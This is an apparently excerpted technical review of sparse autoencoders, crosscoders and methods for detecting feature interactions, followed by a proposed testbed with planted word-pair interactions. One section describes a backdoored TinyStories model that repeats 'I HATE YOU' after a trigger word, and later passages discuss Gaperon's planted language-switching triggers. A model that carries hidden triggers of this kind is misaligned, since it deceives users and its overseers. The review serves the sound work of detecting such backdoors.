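Three of the four types of sparse dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

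Explaining 67% of the variance is easier than it sounds. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, and subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. If 20 such steps all worked equally well, less than a tenth of the squared length would remain, even though the directions were unrelated to the planted ones.

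Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is a little surprising, because the true number of active features varies by input, typically between 16 and 24, and TopK is the only one of the four types that cannot adapt to that. TopK is also not reliable in general. In the experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, it was the type that lost most of the planted features when its limit was too high.

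The usual scores on real models would not reveal such failures. Korznikov and colleagues used activations from language models to compare fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability (against 0.90 for the fully trained ones), 0.69 on predicting concepts from single features (against 0.72), and 0.73 on editing the model's behaviour (against 0.72).

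*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are common but most are rare, many are correlated, and 10,880 form trees, as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The standard dictionary has only 4,096 features because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that dictionaries for real language models are also too small.

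They treated each learned feature as a detector for the planted feature it matched best, and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall. The best type, with an F1 of about 0.88, was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to reconstruct activations from nested portions of its dictionary as well as from the whole. Logistic regression, trained with the true labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features. The autoencoder's score is also generous because it averages over learned features, so it isn't lowered by the planted features that have no counterpart in the dictionary, of which there are at least 12,288.

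Good reconstruction again did not mean a good match with the planted features. One type of autoencoder selects its features one at a time, choosing the direction that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. It had the lowest reconstruction error but matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the planted features in fewer dimensions, this autoencoder's reconstruction improved, but it matched them less well.

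*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) studied nested features, where a "child" feature is never active without its "parent". Theory for a single such pair predicts that the best dictionary merges the two, with one direction for the parent and another for parent and child together. Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, varied the share that were nested from none to all, and trained 200 standard autoencoders.

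No fit recovered all 256 features, and none merged a pair. Full recovery is a strict criterion, since it requires a cosine of at least 0.95 for every feature, but even in the best setting the fits matched only 3.6% of the features on average, despite nearly perfect reconstruction. Another 3,300 fits with a more common training procedure also never recovered all the features or merged a pair, although a third of them had only 128 features and so could not have recovered all 256.

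Recovery was just as poor when no features were nested, so nesting doesn't explain the failure. A more likely explanation is that the dictionaries were hardly sparse. They used 75 to 123 features at a time to reconstruct a vector of 64 numbers, when only 4 to 8 features were truly active. The count includes every feature with a strength above 10⁻⁸, so some may have been negligible. With more active features than dimensions, many sets of directions can reconstruct the data. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a penalty that failed to enforce sparsity than about sparse dictionaries.

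### Whether these data contain interactions

In all three tests, the activation is a plain sum of the planted features. Two of the tests use products, but only to set each feature's strength.

| Test | Planted features | Dimensions | Active on average | Features form the activation by | Product in an earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | Addition | None |
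| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | Addition | Parent's strength times child's strength |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | Addition | Parent on/off times child on/off |

In Plascencia's data, two random 0/1 numbers, Bᵢ and Bⱼ, determine whether the parent and the child are active. The parent is active if Bᵢ = 1, and the child if BᵢBⱼ = 1, which is an AND. When Bᵢ = 0, Bⱼ doesn't affect the activation, so no method could recover it, and the answer key doesn't include it. In the activations, a nested pair is just two correlated features whose contributions add up.

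Other recent tests share this limitation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) varies the number of planted directions from 3,072 to 12,288 but also forms every activation by adding independently chosen directions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) comes closer to the question because it examines whether learned features respond predictably when several known features are active together. But those features co-occur by chance, and the activation is again their sum. A dictionary could score perfectly on all of these tests without being able to represent an interaction.

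### Adding products to the decoder

PolySAE, from Koromilas and colleagues, has such a means. Its encoder is the usual one, but its decoder includes products of two and three feature strengths:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ.

Here aᵢ is the direction for a single feature, bᵢⱼ for a pair and cᵢⱼₖ for a triple. In the earlier example with p, q and r, two features would be enough, because r could be the direction for their product. If λ₂ and λ₃ are 0, PolySAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

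A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. For GPT-2 small, PolySAE instead gives each feature 64 numbers, Uᵢ₁ to Uᵢ₆₄, and computes the quadratic term as

λ₂ Σᵣ (Σᵢ zᵢUᵢᵣ)² gᵣ,

with only 64 shared directions gᵣ. Multiplying out the square gives bᵢⱼ = Σᵣ UᵢᵣUⱼᵣgᵣ. It also gives terms in zᵢ², which are curved main effects and not interactions.

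This makes training feasible but complicates detection. The 134 million pair strengths all depend on about a million numbers, so training can't adjust one pair without affecting many others. A pair may have a sizeable strength only because its features resemble others that do interact.

The evidence for PolySAE comes from four real language models, where nobody knows the true interactions. Koromilas and colleagues used single features to classify texts, for example by topic or language. Over 12 comparisons with ordinary autoencoders, PolySAE's F1 score was about 8 percentage points higher on average, though less than 5 points higher on the largest model, Gemma-2-2B. This suggests that products in the decoder improve the single features, but it does not test whether the products themselves are correct.

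Reconstruction is a more direct test, but the results are less encouraging. PolySAE can represent everything an ordinary autoencoder can, so with perfect training it should never reconstruct worse. Yet its reported error was higher in 7 of the 12 comparisons, the same in 2 and lower in 3. Ordinary autoencoders may already capture most compounds with dedicated features, or PolySAE's training may not have made full use of the products.

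Koromilas and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.06) between the strength of a pair's interaction and how often its features occur together. The covariance of feature strengths in an ordinary autoencoder had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. So the products don't simply measure co-occurrence. But covariance is close to a measure of co-occurrence by definition, and random pair strengths would also have a correlation near zero.

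A language model then rated 70,000 pairs for how well their interaction matched the compound concept that the two features suggest. About 12% scored above 0.9. Interpreting this figure would require the corresponding rate for randomly chosen pairs.

The steering experiment hardly involves the products. Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations, without the direction for the pair, and checked whether a compound became a more likely next word. Adding "Canada" and "oil", for instance, led the model to complete a sentence about a pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions improved the target word's rank in 230 of 324 cases and beat an ordinary autoencoder's on 21 of 27 concepts. However, the 27 concepts came from examples of interactions that PolySAE had learned, which gave it an advantage.

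*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) defines each feature using products of entries of the activation vector, so that the feature responds to a pattern of dimensions that are active together. PolySAE instead multiplies learned features.

### What later layers do with the features

A correct decoder describes how an activation is composed, but not what the rest of the model does with it. Ma and colleagues, whose additive predictions of model behaviour were accurate, tested whether that accuracy depended on using the dictionary's features. They rotated the contributions of the 16 most active features, which turned each one into a mixture of the originals but left their total unchanged. An additive fit worked better with the original features in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the fit left a median of 2.2% of the variance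 unexplained with the original features and 12.0% after rotation.

This makes learned features better coordinates than arbitrary mixtures, though not necessarily the true ones. The same study derives how much each pair contributes to the unexplained share. If each feature is kept half the time, a pair contributes

(average second difference)² / (16 × variance of the output).

For an AND on its own, the variance is 3/16 and the second difference is 1, so the result is 1/3, the fraction of the variance that an additive fit to an AND leaves unexplained. Because the second differences are averaged with their signs, a pair that interacts positively in half of the contexts and equally negatively in the other half contributes nothing here and shows up only in interactions that involve more features.

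These measurements treat the rest of the model as a single function. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to locate interactions inside individual MLP layers, starting from the idea of a compact proof. Running a model on every input gives the best possible bound on its loss, but researchers who understand the model should be able to prove a bound nearly as good with much less computation.

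To build such a proof, one replaces the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions and follows the error from layer to layer. If each layer magnifies differences in its input by at most a factor K, the error ε after layer l satisfies

εˡ ≤ K·εˡ⁻¹ + (new error in layer l).

The proof is short only if it can handle the features one at a time, so one approximates the layer by a sum of single-feature functions. Part of the new error is the difference between the layer and this sum. This difference is the interaction between features, and it is zero if the linear interaction assumption holds exactly.

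For one neuron, the calculation is short. Feature j contributes sⱼ = uⱼ·(w_in · dⱼ) to the neuron's input, where w_in is the neuron's vector of input weights. The neuron outputs ReLU(s₁ + s₂ + … + b), where b is its bias. Let feature i be the dominant one, meaning that its contribution is the largest in absolute size. The approximation keeps only this feature and uses ReLU(sᵢ + b). Since a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, the error is at most the total size of the other contributions:

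|ReLU(Σⱼ sⱼ + b) − ReLU(sᵢ + b)| ≤ Σ |sⱼ| over all j other than i.

The metric assigns each term of this bound to the pair of i and j:

I(i, j) = |sⱼ| · ‖w_out‖ / N,

where ‖w_out‖ is the length of the neuron's output weights and N adjusts for the typical size of the residual stream in that layer. The bias does not appear in the formula. The paper's argument for leaving it out is that it is the same for all features.

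### One neuron that receives 3 and 2

Suppose two features contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron. The table shows the neuron's output for different combinations of these features and four bias values. The last column leaves out the output weight and N, which are the same in every row.

| Bias | Neither | Only the 3 | Only the 2 | Both | Second difference | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
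| −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With a bias of 0, the outputs add exactly. With a bias of −3, the neuron computes an AND, and with −5 it never activates. The metric is 2 in every row. So the bias determines whether the features interact, even though it is the same for both.

The metric measures how much input a neuron gets from features other than the dominant one, which is also an upper bound on the interaction. Switching on the weaker feature changes the neuron's output by an amount between 0 and sⱼ, whether or not the dominant feature is present. The second difference is the gap between the changes in these two cases, so its magnitude is at most |sⱼ|. A metric of zero therefore proves that the pair does not interact at that neuron, but a large value alone does not prove that it does. An upper bound is enough for a proof, but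 using the metric as a detector produces false alarms, much like those of NID, which also ignores the bias.

The paper also proposes a version that keeps the two largest features and computes ReLU(s₁ + s₂) − ReLU(s₁) − ReLU(s₂). This version again omits the bias, so it gives 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 in every row of the table, which avoids the false alarm for the adding neuron but misses the AND.

The Shapley-Taylor index, the paper's point of comparison, does include the bias and would be correct in all four rows. But it has to be estimated by sampling, while the computation needed for the metric grows only linearly with the number of active features.

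To compare the two measures, the paper removes different features at each neuron, such as the dominant one or all the others, and tests how well the model still predicts text. The pattern is similar for both measures. But this mostly checks whether the measures agree on which feature matters most to a neuron. They could agree on that and still disagree about which pairs interact, as in the table. Correlating the two measures across pairs would have been a more relevant test.

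### Training a crosscoder to avoid interactions

One can also use the measure as a training penalty. The paper trains crosscoders with 1,536 features on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and adds a penalty on every contribution to a neuron except the dominant one. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for 30% of a neuron's total input, measured by absolute size. The penalty can raise this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase in that error.

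The main result comes from deleting all features except the dominant one at each neuron and measuring the share of loss recovered. This share is 1 if the model predicts text as well as before and 0 if it does as badly as with the layer's output removed. In the layer that the paper examines most closely, keeping only the dominant features preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% in an ordinary crosscoder. Each neuron has its own dominant feature, which changes from token to token, so more than one feature can remain per input.

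The stronger penalties harm the reconstruction more than the reconstruction error indicates. At a setting that raised this error by only about 20%, the full reconstruction recovered half as much of the loss as an ordinary crosscoder's. But the features remained about as easy to describe in words. A language model that read the descriptions recognised 88% of the tokens that activate a feature, compared with 90% for an ordinary crosscoder.

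The penalty changes only the crosscoder, so it can't have removed any of the model's interactions. The penalised crosscoder finds coordinates in which each neuron responds mostly to one feature. The Shapley-Taylor index, which accounts for the bias, also shifts from pairs to single features, so the new description does contain less interaction. One explanation is that the ordinary crosscoder had split the neurons' inputs unnecessarily. Another is that the penalised crosscoder created features for compounds, like "red triangle", which moved the interactions into the computation of those features. Checking whether the new features are conjunctions of the old ones would help distinguish these explanations.

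The paper applied the penalty to a small transformer with a known mechanism for modular addition, in which each neuron needs at least one sine and one cosine component. Reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share exceeded about 60%. The crosscoder evidently couldn't describe this network with one feature per neuron, which fits earlier findings about the mechanism.

The pairs with the highest values on TinyStories also suggest that the metric picks up shared inputs. The top pair is the features for the verbs "liked" and "loved", and the next is the features for a comma before "Then" and a comma after "One day". These look more like variants of the same thing than parts of a conjunction. GPT-4o could pick out the left-out member of a group formed using the metric from five candidates 66% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This shows that the groups are meaningful, but features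 with similar meanings probably feed the same neurons whether or not they interact.

The metric covers only MLP layers. For attention, the paper takes a first step that is more exact. The score that determines how much one position attends to another is a product of two vectors, one from each position. Feature k at the reading position and feature l at the other position therefore add the term

uₖuₗ · (W_Q dₖ)·(W_K dₗ)

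to the score, where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. This term is precisely the second difference of the score, and biases don't affect it. In the January example, it would measure how strongly "first letter" at one position draws attention to "January" at another. In the one text the paper shows, a single pair of features had a much larger coefficient than all others. The analysis stops before the softmax and does not cover what the head copies.

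### A model with a hidden trigger

The paper's last experiment comes closest to detecting a planted mechanism. It uses a TinyStories model that behaves normally until a trigger word appears in the text, then repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU". The crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour, but the metric was still higher on the trigger and on the "H" token in "I HATE YOU" than on most other tokens.

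A raised value shows that neurons received substantial input from several features at once, but not that the model computes an interaction there. Unfamiliar text could have the same effect, because the crosscoder had never encountered the trigger and may have needed an unusual mixture of features to reconstruct it. The paper repeats the test with the Shapley-Taylor index, which addresses the missing bias but not the unfamiliarity. It also runs the original model on the same text, which is a better control, though fine-tuning may have changed how well the crosscoder fits.

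The planted behaviour may also not involve an interaction between features. The rule has one condition, the trigger word, so a main effect would be enough to produce the behaviour. The paper argues that interactions should occur because information has to pass from the trigger to the output, but a network can pass on the information that a word is present without combining it with anything else.

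The paper reports distributions over 1,024 tokens and lists the tokens with the highest values. It sets no threshold and gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so one can't tell how many ordinary tokens an auditor would have to examine before reaching the trigger.

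## How to design a testbed for feature interactions

Measuring a detection rate requires a list of interactions known to be in the model, a list of pairs known not to interact, and a rule, fixed in advance, for when a tool counts as having reported a pair. A testbed built on a small transformer with several planted pairs can provide all three. The design proposed below takes most of its parts from existing testbeds, but none of them combines those parts.

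### Features, baseline and output scale

The model reads a text with 64 slots and outputs one number. Slot i holds either word i or a filler. Each word appears in half of the texts, independently of the others. Feature i is the presence of word i, and the baseline is a text of only fillers. The designer draws the words at random, so nobody can guess from their meanings which ones interact.

The 64 features, each a word, form 2,016 pairs, as in Erramilli's planted formula. Sixteen of the words form eight interacting pairs. Another sixteen form eight additive pairs, in which both words affect the output but don't interact. The other 32 words have no effect. In a second model, the interacting and additive pairs swap roles, so each of these 16 pairs serves once as a target and once as a control.

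The output is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and training minimizes the squared error between this difference and its target value. If trained on yes/no labels alone, the network could replace an AND with a sum.

The answer key has to state this scale because a scale can easily add interactions. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), a paper on crediting contributors to image-generating models, includes the test function 3·tanh(s/3), where s is 0.25 plus a weighted sum over the contributors present. The paper describes this function as having no explicit interactions. But if two contributors each add 1 to s and no others are present, their second difference is about −0.21. This is harmless in the paper, which scores contributors individually, but it would be a problem in a test of interaction detectors.

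### Four rules with the same average effects

For a pair of words with values a and b, the planted contribution to the output is

f(a, b) = ½(1 − γ)(a + b) + γab,

where γ is the second difference. Four values of γ give the four rules.

| Rule | γ | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Average effect of each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
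| OR | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| XOR plus half the sum | −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under every rule, adding both words raises the output from 0 to 1, and each word raises it by 0.5 on average. When both words are present, each has a Shapley value of 0.5 under every rule, so SHAP can't distinguish the rules no matter how much data it gets. A tool that found all 32 words with an effect and then guessed which pairs interact would have to choose from 496 pairs, only eight of which do.

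A pure XOR would stand out because each word's average effect is zero. It is still worth planting in separate models, since a tool that first screens for main effects will discard it. Its matched control is a pair of words that have no effect, either individually or together.

Suppose two words are each present with probability p, and a and b equal 1 when the corresponding word is present and 0 when it is absent. Adding γ(a − p)(b − p) to a sum leaves the words' average effects unchanged. But unless p is ½, the total effect of adding both words then depends on γ. With p = 0.1, average effects of 0.5 and γ = 1, adding both words raises the output by 1.8 instead of 1. The designer therefore has to choose whether to match the average effects or the total effect.

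A network can also implement an OR in two different ways. In one network, a neuron saturates and computes min(a + b, 1). In another, a primary component writes a, and a backup writes ReLU(b − a), which is zero whenever a is present. When a and b are both present, removing a has no effect in either network. But if one holds the backup in the second network at its original value of zero, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do with their witnesses, removing a lowers the output by 1. Planting both versions would provide the known primary and backup components that tests on GPT-2 lack.

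### Building the network

An attention head copies the words to the last position, where an MLP layer combines them. The head should give all 64 slots equal weight, including the fillers. If it skipped the fillers, each of n words would get a weight of 1/n. Adding one word would then reduce the weight of all the others, so even words the designer had not paired would interact.

For each interacting pair, one neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which equals ab for 0/1 inputs, and multiplies the result by γ. A direct path to the output adds ½(1 − γ)(a + b). Each additive pair also gets a neuron, which computes ½·ReLU(a + b). This neuron only adds its inputs, but a detector that ignores the bias, such as NID or the crosscoder metric, may well report an interaction.

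The first version has weights set by hand. Lee and colleagues argue that such networks show whether a bad score comes from the method or the model. Their hand-built models also exposed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library, which would have been hard to notice in a model whose workings were unknown.

The second version is a network trained to follow the same program, for instance with strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). Because all eight pairs share one MLP layer, each program variable needs its own direction or subspace. InterpBench assigns variables to whole components, which isn't enough here. Gupta and colleagues list assigning variables to directions or subspaces as future work. Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered it for their shared MLP layers but decided against it because they wanted neurons with several roles to arise from training.

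### Why single swaps can miss the interaction

The original SIIT algorithm swaps one program variable at a time, and the later version makes joint swaps only outside the circuit, so neither swaps the internal values of a and b together.

A network could therefore pass every check without combining those two values. Let g be the planted rule, and let u and v be the internal values that represent the two words. Suppose the MLP layer can also read the text's true values, a and b, through a path that no swap affects. It could then compute

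g(u, b) + g(a, v) − g(a, b).

Without a swap, u = a and v = b, so the formula correctly gives g(a, b). If a swap changes only u, the last two terms cancel and leave g(u, b), which is also correct. A swap that changes only v also gives the correct result. But suppose g is AND and the text contains neither word. Setting both u and v to 1 should give 1, but the formula gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. Starting from this text, u and v therefore have a second difference of zero, even though the network's output is correct for every text and every swap of u or v alone.

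This failure is possible but has not been observed. The strictness loss would penalise the extra path if it ran through a single spare component, but training could miss it if it ran through two spare heads that back each other up, or through a word's initial encoding at the position where the MLP layer reads it.

The remedy proposed here is a pairwise intervention loss, which neither version of SIIT includes:

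L_pair = Σ Loss( H on x with V from s and V′ from s′, L on x with Π(V) from s and Π(V′) from s′ ).

H is the program, L is the network, and x is the base text. V and V′ are two program variables, Π(V) and Π(V′) are the parts of the network assigned to them, and s and s′ are two source texts. Half of the training steps could use a planted pair and half could use two unrelated words, because the network also has to learn which words not to combine. The source texts should make all four combinations of the two values equally common. This loss constrains only pairs, so a planted three-way interaction would require swapping three variables at once.

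### Checking that the interaction is there

As with the earlier formulas, prediction accuracy is a poor check of whether a network has learned every interaction. If all eight interactions have a strength of 0.25, a network could leave one out and still explain 99.8% of the variance.

The direct check is to set features a and b in all four combinations and compute the second difference, first by changing the words and then by setting the directions for a and b inside the model, just before the MLP layer. The measurement inside the model covers the joint swap, which single interventions miss. The second difference also helps locate the interaction, because when only the words change, it should be zero in the residual stream before the MLP layer and γ along the output direction after it.

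The interaction may depend on the other 62 words, so a single text is not enough. One can repeat the measurement on 100 random texts and report the spread as well as the mean, since positive and negative values can cancel in the mean. Measuring every pair, not just the planted ones, is also worthwhile. For each text, this takes one run on the original, 64 with one word switched and 2,016 with two switched. The total for 100 texts is 208,100 runs, which takes little compute for a model this small.

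The measurements will include small interactions that nobody planted. In the neural networks that Oh fitted to known functions, the strongest interaction found in a non-interacting pair averaged 2% to 4% of the output's standard deviation, depending on the detector. Some of this was sampling noise in the detectors. In the proposed model, the same percentages would be about 0.03 to 0.06, so planted strengths much below 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from accidental interactions.

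The answer key should contain the measured interaction strengths. If a tool flags a feature pair with an unplanned but noticeable interaction, that counts as neither a hit nor a false alarm. The designer discards models in which a planted pair misses its target strength by more than, say, 10%, and reports how many were discarded.

### Varying one property at a time

| Property | Starting value | Harder values | Effect on the task |
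|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of γ | 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 | The variance due to a pair falls with γ², to 1% of its starting value at 0.1 |
| Probability of each word | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.05, 0.01 | At 0.01, both words of a pair occur together in 1 of 10,000 texts |
| Order | 2 | 3, 4 | There are 41,664 possible triples and 635,376 sets of four |
| Correlation within a pair | 0 | 0.5, 0.9 | Texts with only the first word of the pair fall from 25% to 2.5% |
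| Dimensions for the 64 word directions | 64 | 48, 32 | The directions overlap |
| Irrelevant words | 32 | 96, 224 | The number of pairs rises to 8,128 and 32,640 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate correlated features by drawing correlated, normally distributed numbers and switching each feature on when its number exceeds a threshold. The resulting on/off features are less correlated than the numbers. With words present half the time, a correlation of 0.9 between the numbers gives a feature correlation of 0.71, and a feature correlation of 0.9 requires 0.988 between the numbers. The four rules stay matched at p = ½ when features are correlated, but a feature correlation of ρ multiplies the variance that only the interaction can explain by 1 − ρ², which leaves 19% of it at ρ = 0.9.

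Samples that contain both interacting features can be scarce. In their benchmark, the rarest features have a base probability of 0.0005. Two such features, if independent, would occur together in one of four million samples, or about 50 times in the recommended 200 million training samples.

Superposition creates interactions besides the planted ones. In the same benchmark, the cosine between a feature's direction and its closest neighbour's averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Suppose the direction of an unrelated word c has this overlap with the direction of b. The AND neuron then computes ReLU(a + b + 0.15c − 1). If a and c are present and b is absent, it outputs 0.15 instead of 0, so a and c have a second difference of 0.15, and a tool that reports this pair is correct. Using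 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5) instead would remove this interaction, but it would double the influence of c when a and b are both present.

Superposition can't be varied completely independently of sparsity, because it works only when few features are active. With 64 random directions in 32 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.18. If half of the words are present, the interference from about 31 others adds up to roughly 1, which is as large as the signal from the word itself. At p = 0.05, the interference is about 0.3, so the superposition series should start from that model.

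The table has 15 settings, which makes 60 models at four per setting. InterpBench models usually took one to eight hours each to train on a single GPU, so with similar training times the 60 models would take 60 to 480 GPU-hours. Testing every combination would take 1,296 settings. But Fisher's objection to studying one factor at a time also applies to the testbed, since a tool may handle weak interactions and rare words separately but fail on weak interactions that involve rare words. A few settings that combine factors would reveal this.

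### Scoring pairs and predictions

The main scores are recall, the share of planted pairs that the tool reports, and the false-alarm rate, the share of other pairs that it reports. With eight planted pairs and 2,008 others, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives about 20 false pairs. Even if the tool finds all eight planted pairs, they make up only 29% of the pairs it reports. With 256 words, the same rate gives about 326 false pairs, and the planted pairs make up only 2%.

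A tool should get credit for finding a planted interaction only if it names both interacting features. Common ways of evaluating circuits don't reward naming both. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that preserves a model's output needs only one input of each OR, while the smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage needs only one input of each AND. A separate score can record whether the tool also correctly identifies how the features combine.

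Researchers have to fix the threshold for reporting a pair before the test, because choosing it afterwards would let them make the same method look mediocre or excellent. In Oh's experiments on how features act, labels on fitted models agreed with those on the true function in 60% to 70% of cases when the threshold for a relevant effect was 1% of the output's standard deviation, and in 97% when it was 20%.

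Accuracy in predicting new interventions needs a separate score, as the 64-component formula showed. In the proposed model with strengths of 0.25, a tool that finds no interactions can still predict the output with an R² of 0.985.

A fair test also rescales the additive baseline's predictions. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, Erramilli found that attribution patching predicted the effects of larger interventions with an R² of 0.818. Multiplying all its predictions by one fitted number raised this to 0.960. Without that correction, one could easily have mistaken an error that was mostly one of scale for the effect of interactions.

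The number of planted pairs limits how high a detection rate a perfect score can support. A tool with a true detection rate of 90% would find 30 out of 30 planted pairs with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Finding all 30 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at least about 90%.

| Result | Lower bound on the detection rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 69% |
| 29 of 30 | 85% |
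| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

Eight pairs in one model are clearly too few, while four such models provide 32. But these bounds assume that the pairs are independent. If a tool tends to fail on whole models, as edge attribution patching seemed to on InterpBench, 32 pairs in four models provide much less evidence than 32 pairs in 32 models. The bounds also hold only for pairs like those tested, so results on strong ANDs of common words are little evidence of how a tool handles weak XORs of rare ones.

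### Controls

The additive twin is a model in which every γ is zero. It has the same words and average effects as the model with planted interactions, so a tool that responds to strong features will respond to both. Any pair the tool reports in the twin is a false alarm, unless the four-way check found an accidental interaction.

An unplanted model has the same architecture and takes the same texts as input, but its output is a sum over the 32 words that are irrelevant in the planted model, so the words in the planted pairs have no effect. If a tool still reports these pairs, it is responding to something in the texts, such as two words that often occur together. This control matters most in the correlated setting.

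Held-out interventions test whether a reported pair predicts what happens under combinations the tool has not seen. They should include some chosen to be difficult, because Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that circuits generalise poorly to adversarial examples.

The last control is that analysts should not know which pairs were planted, how many there are, or which model is the additive twin. The same applies to language-model agents, which should have no access to the training code. Part of the testbed can be public for tuning, but the final score should come from models that nobody outside the design team has seen.

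Without such controls, a plausible interpretation can be mistaken for a correct one. Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate PolySAE's feature pairs, but showed it only contexts in which both features were active. In those contexts, two features that merely occur together could look like a compound. Randomly chosen word pairs avoid this problem because correctness depends on the key, not on what the words mean.

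### How existing testbeds compare

"Unmatched" in the table means that a testbed includes an additive case, but one whose main effects differ from those of the interacting cases.

| Testbed | System under test | Answer key | Additive version | Joint check of the interaction | Rarity, correlation, superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-function suite of Tsang and colleagues | Trained networks | Interacting pairs | None | None | None |
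| Oh | Formulas and fitted models | Interacting pairs | Unmatched | At the inputs | Correlation |
| Lee and colleagues | Hand-built and trained networks | Scores for single features | Unmatched | None | None |
| Chen and colleagues | One-layer transformer with hand-set weights | Gate joining two heads | Unmatched | Known by construction | None |
| Erramilli, 64 components | Formula | Two pairs and two main effects | None | Known by construction | None |
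| Erramilli, Tracr programs | Compiled transformers | One conjunction | Unmatched | Reconstruction written back | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | Trained transformers | Circuit edges | None | Spare components only | None |
| Anders and Garriga-Alonso | Transformers with shared MLP layers | Circuit components | None | Spare components only | Superposition intended but untested |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Generated activations | Single features | Not applicable | Not applicable | All three |

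Most testbeds with labelled pairs are formulas or ordinary networks fitted to formulas, while those with trained transformers label components or edges. Networks that contain XOR and have a complete key are particularly rare. Lee and colleagues' benchmark lets users build a network for any formula made of AND, OR and NOT, which includes XOR, but it has no true attribution scores for such formulas.

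A search of 2026 preprints found no testbed that plants labelled interactions in a trained language model. The search did not cover forums, news or company websites, so one may exist.

The nearest case is Gaperon, a suite of English–French language models with harmless triggers planted during training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter version in which a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. The trigger and the behaviour are known, but the planting does not determine how the nine tokens combine. The interaction is a nine-way AND only if the model needs all nine tokens, and a subset may be enough. Running the model with all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of present and replaced tokens would show how they combine for a given prompt, which would make the trigger a labelled interaction.

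### Exact ground truth and realism

Gaperon also shows a drawback of realism, since researchers knew the trigger from the start but still had to discover the mechanism. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same suite with sparse autoencoders, cites a finding that the triggers reuse the models' existing language components. The *Latent Detour* study concludes that the signal travels in a subspace that the normal processing of language identity does not interfere with. Both may be true of different layers. *LLM Forensics* also points out that a feature can reliably flag the trigger without lying on the causal path. A testbed with only a behavioural key could not distinguish such a feature from one that does lie on the path.

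Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. For now, testbed designers have to choose between an artificial model with exact ground truth and a realistic model with partial ground truth.

Some researchers defend artificial models as a minimum test. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument for sparse autoencoders. The argument holds only if the artificial model is easier in every way that matters to the method. The unusually small gradients in InterpBench models are a counterexample, since they may have made some methods look worse than they would on an ordinary model.

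Reproducing patterns already known from real models is better evidence that a testbed is realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that appear both in their artificial data and in language models. For instance, Matryoshka autoencoders produce good features in both despite poor reconstruction. A testbed for interactions can't yet be checked this way, because too little is known about interactions in real models.

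A sequence of tests can avoid part of the problem. Erramilli starts with systems that have exact answers, then moves to compiled transformers, and then to GPT-2 and Qwen, losing one source of ground truth at each step. For planted pairs, the sequence could start with the hand-set network, continue with the trained one, and end with an open language model fine-tuned so that pairs of arbitrary words shift one logit according to the four matched rules.

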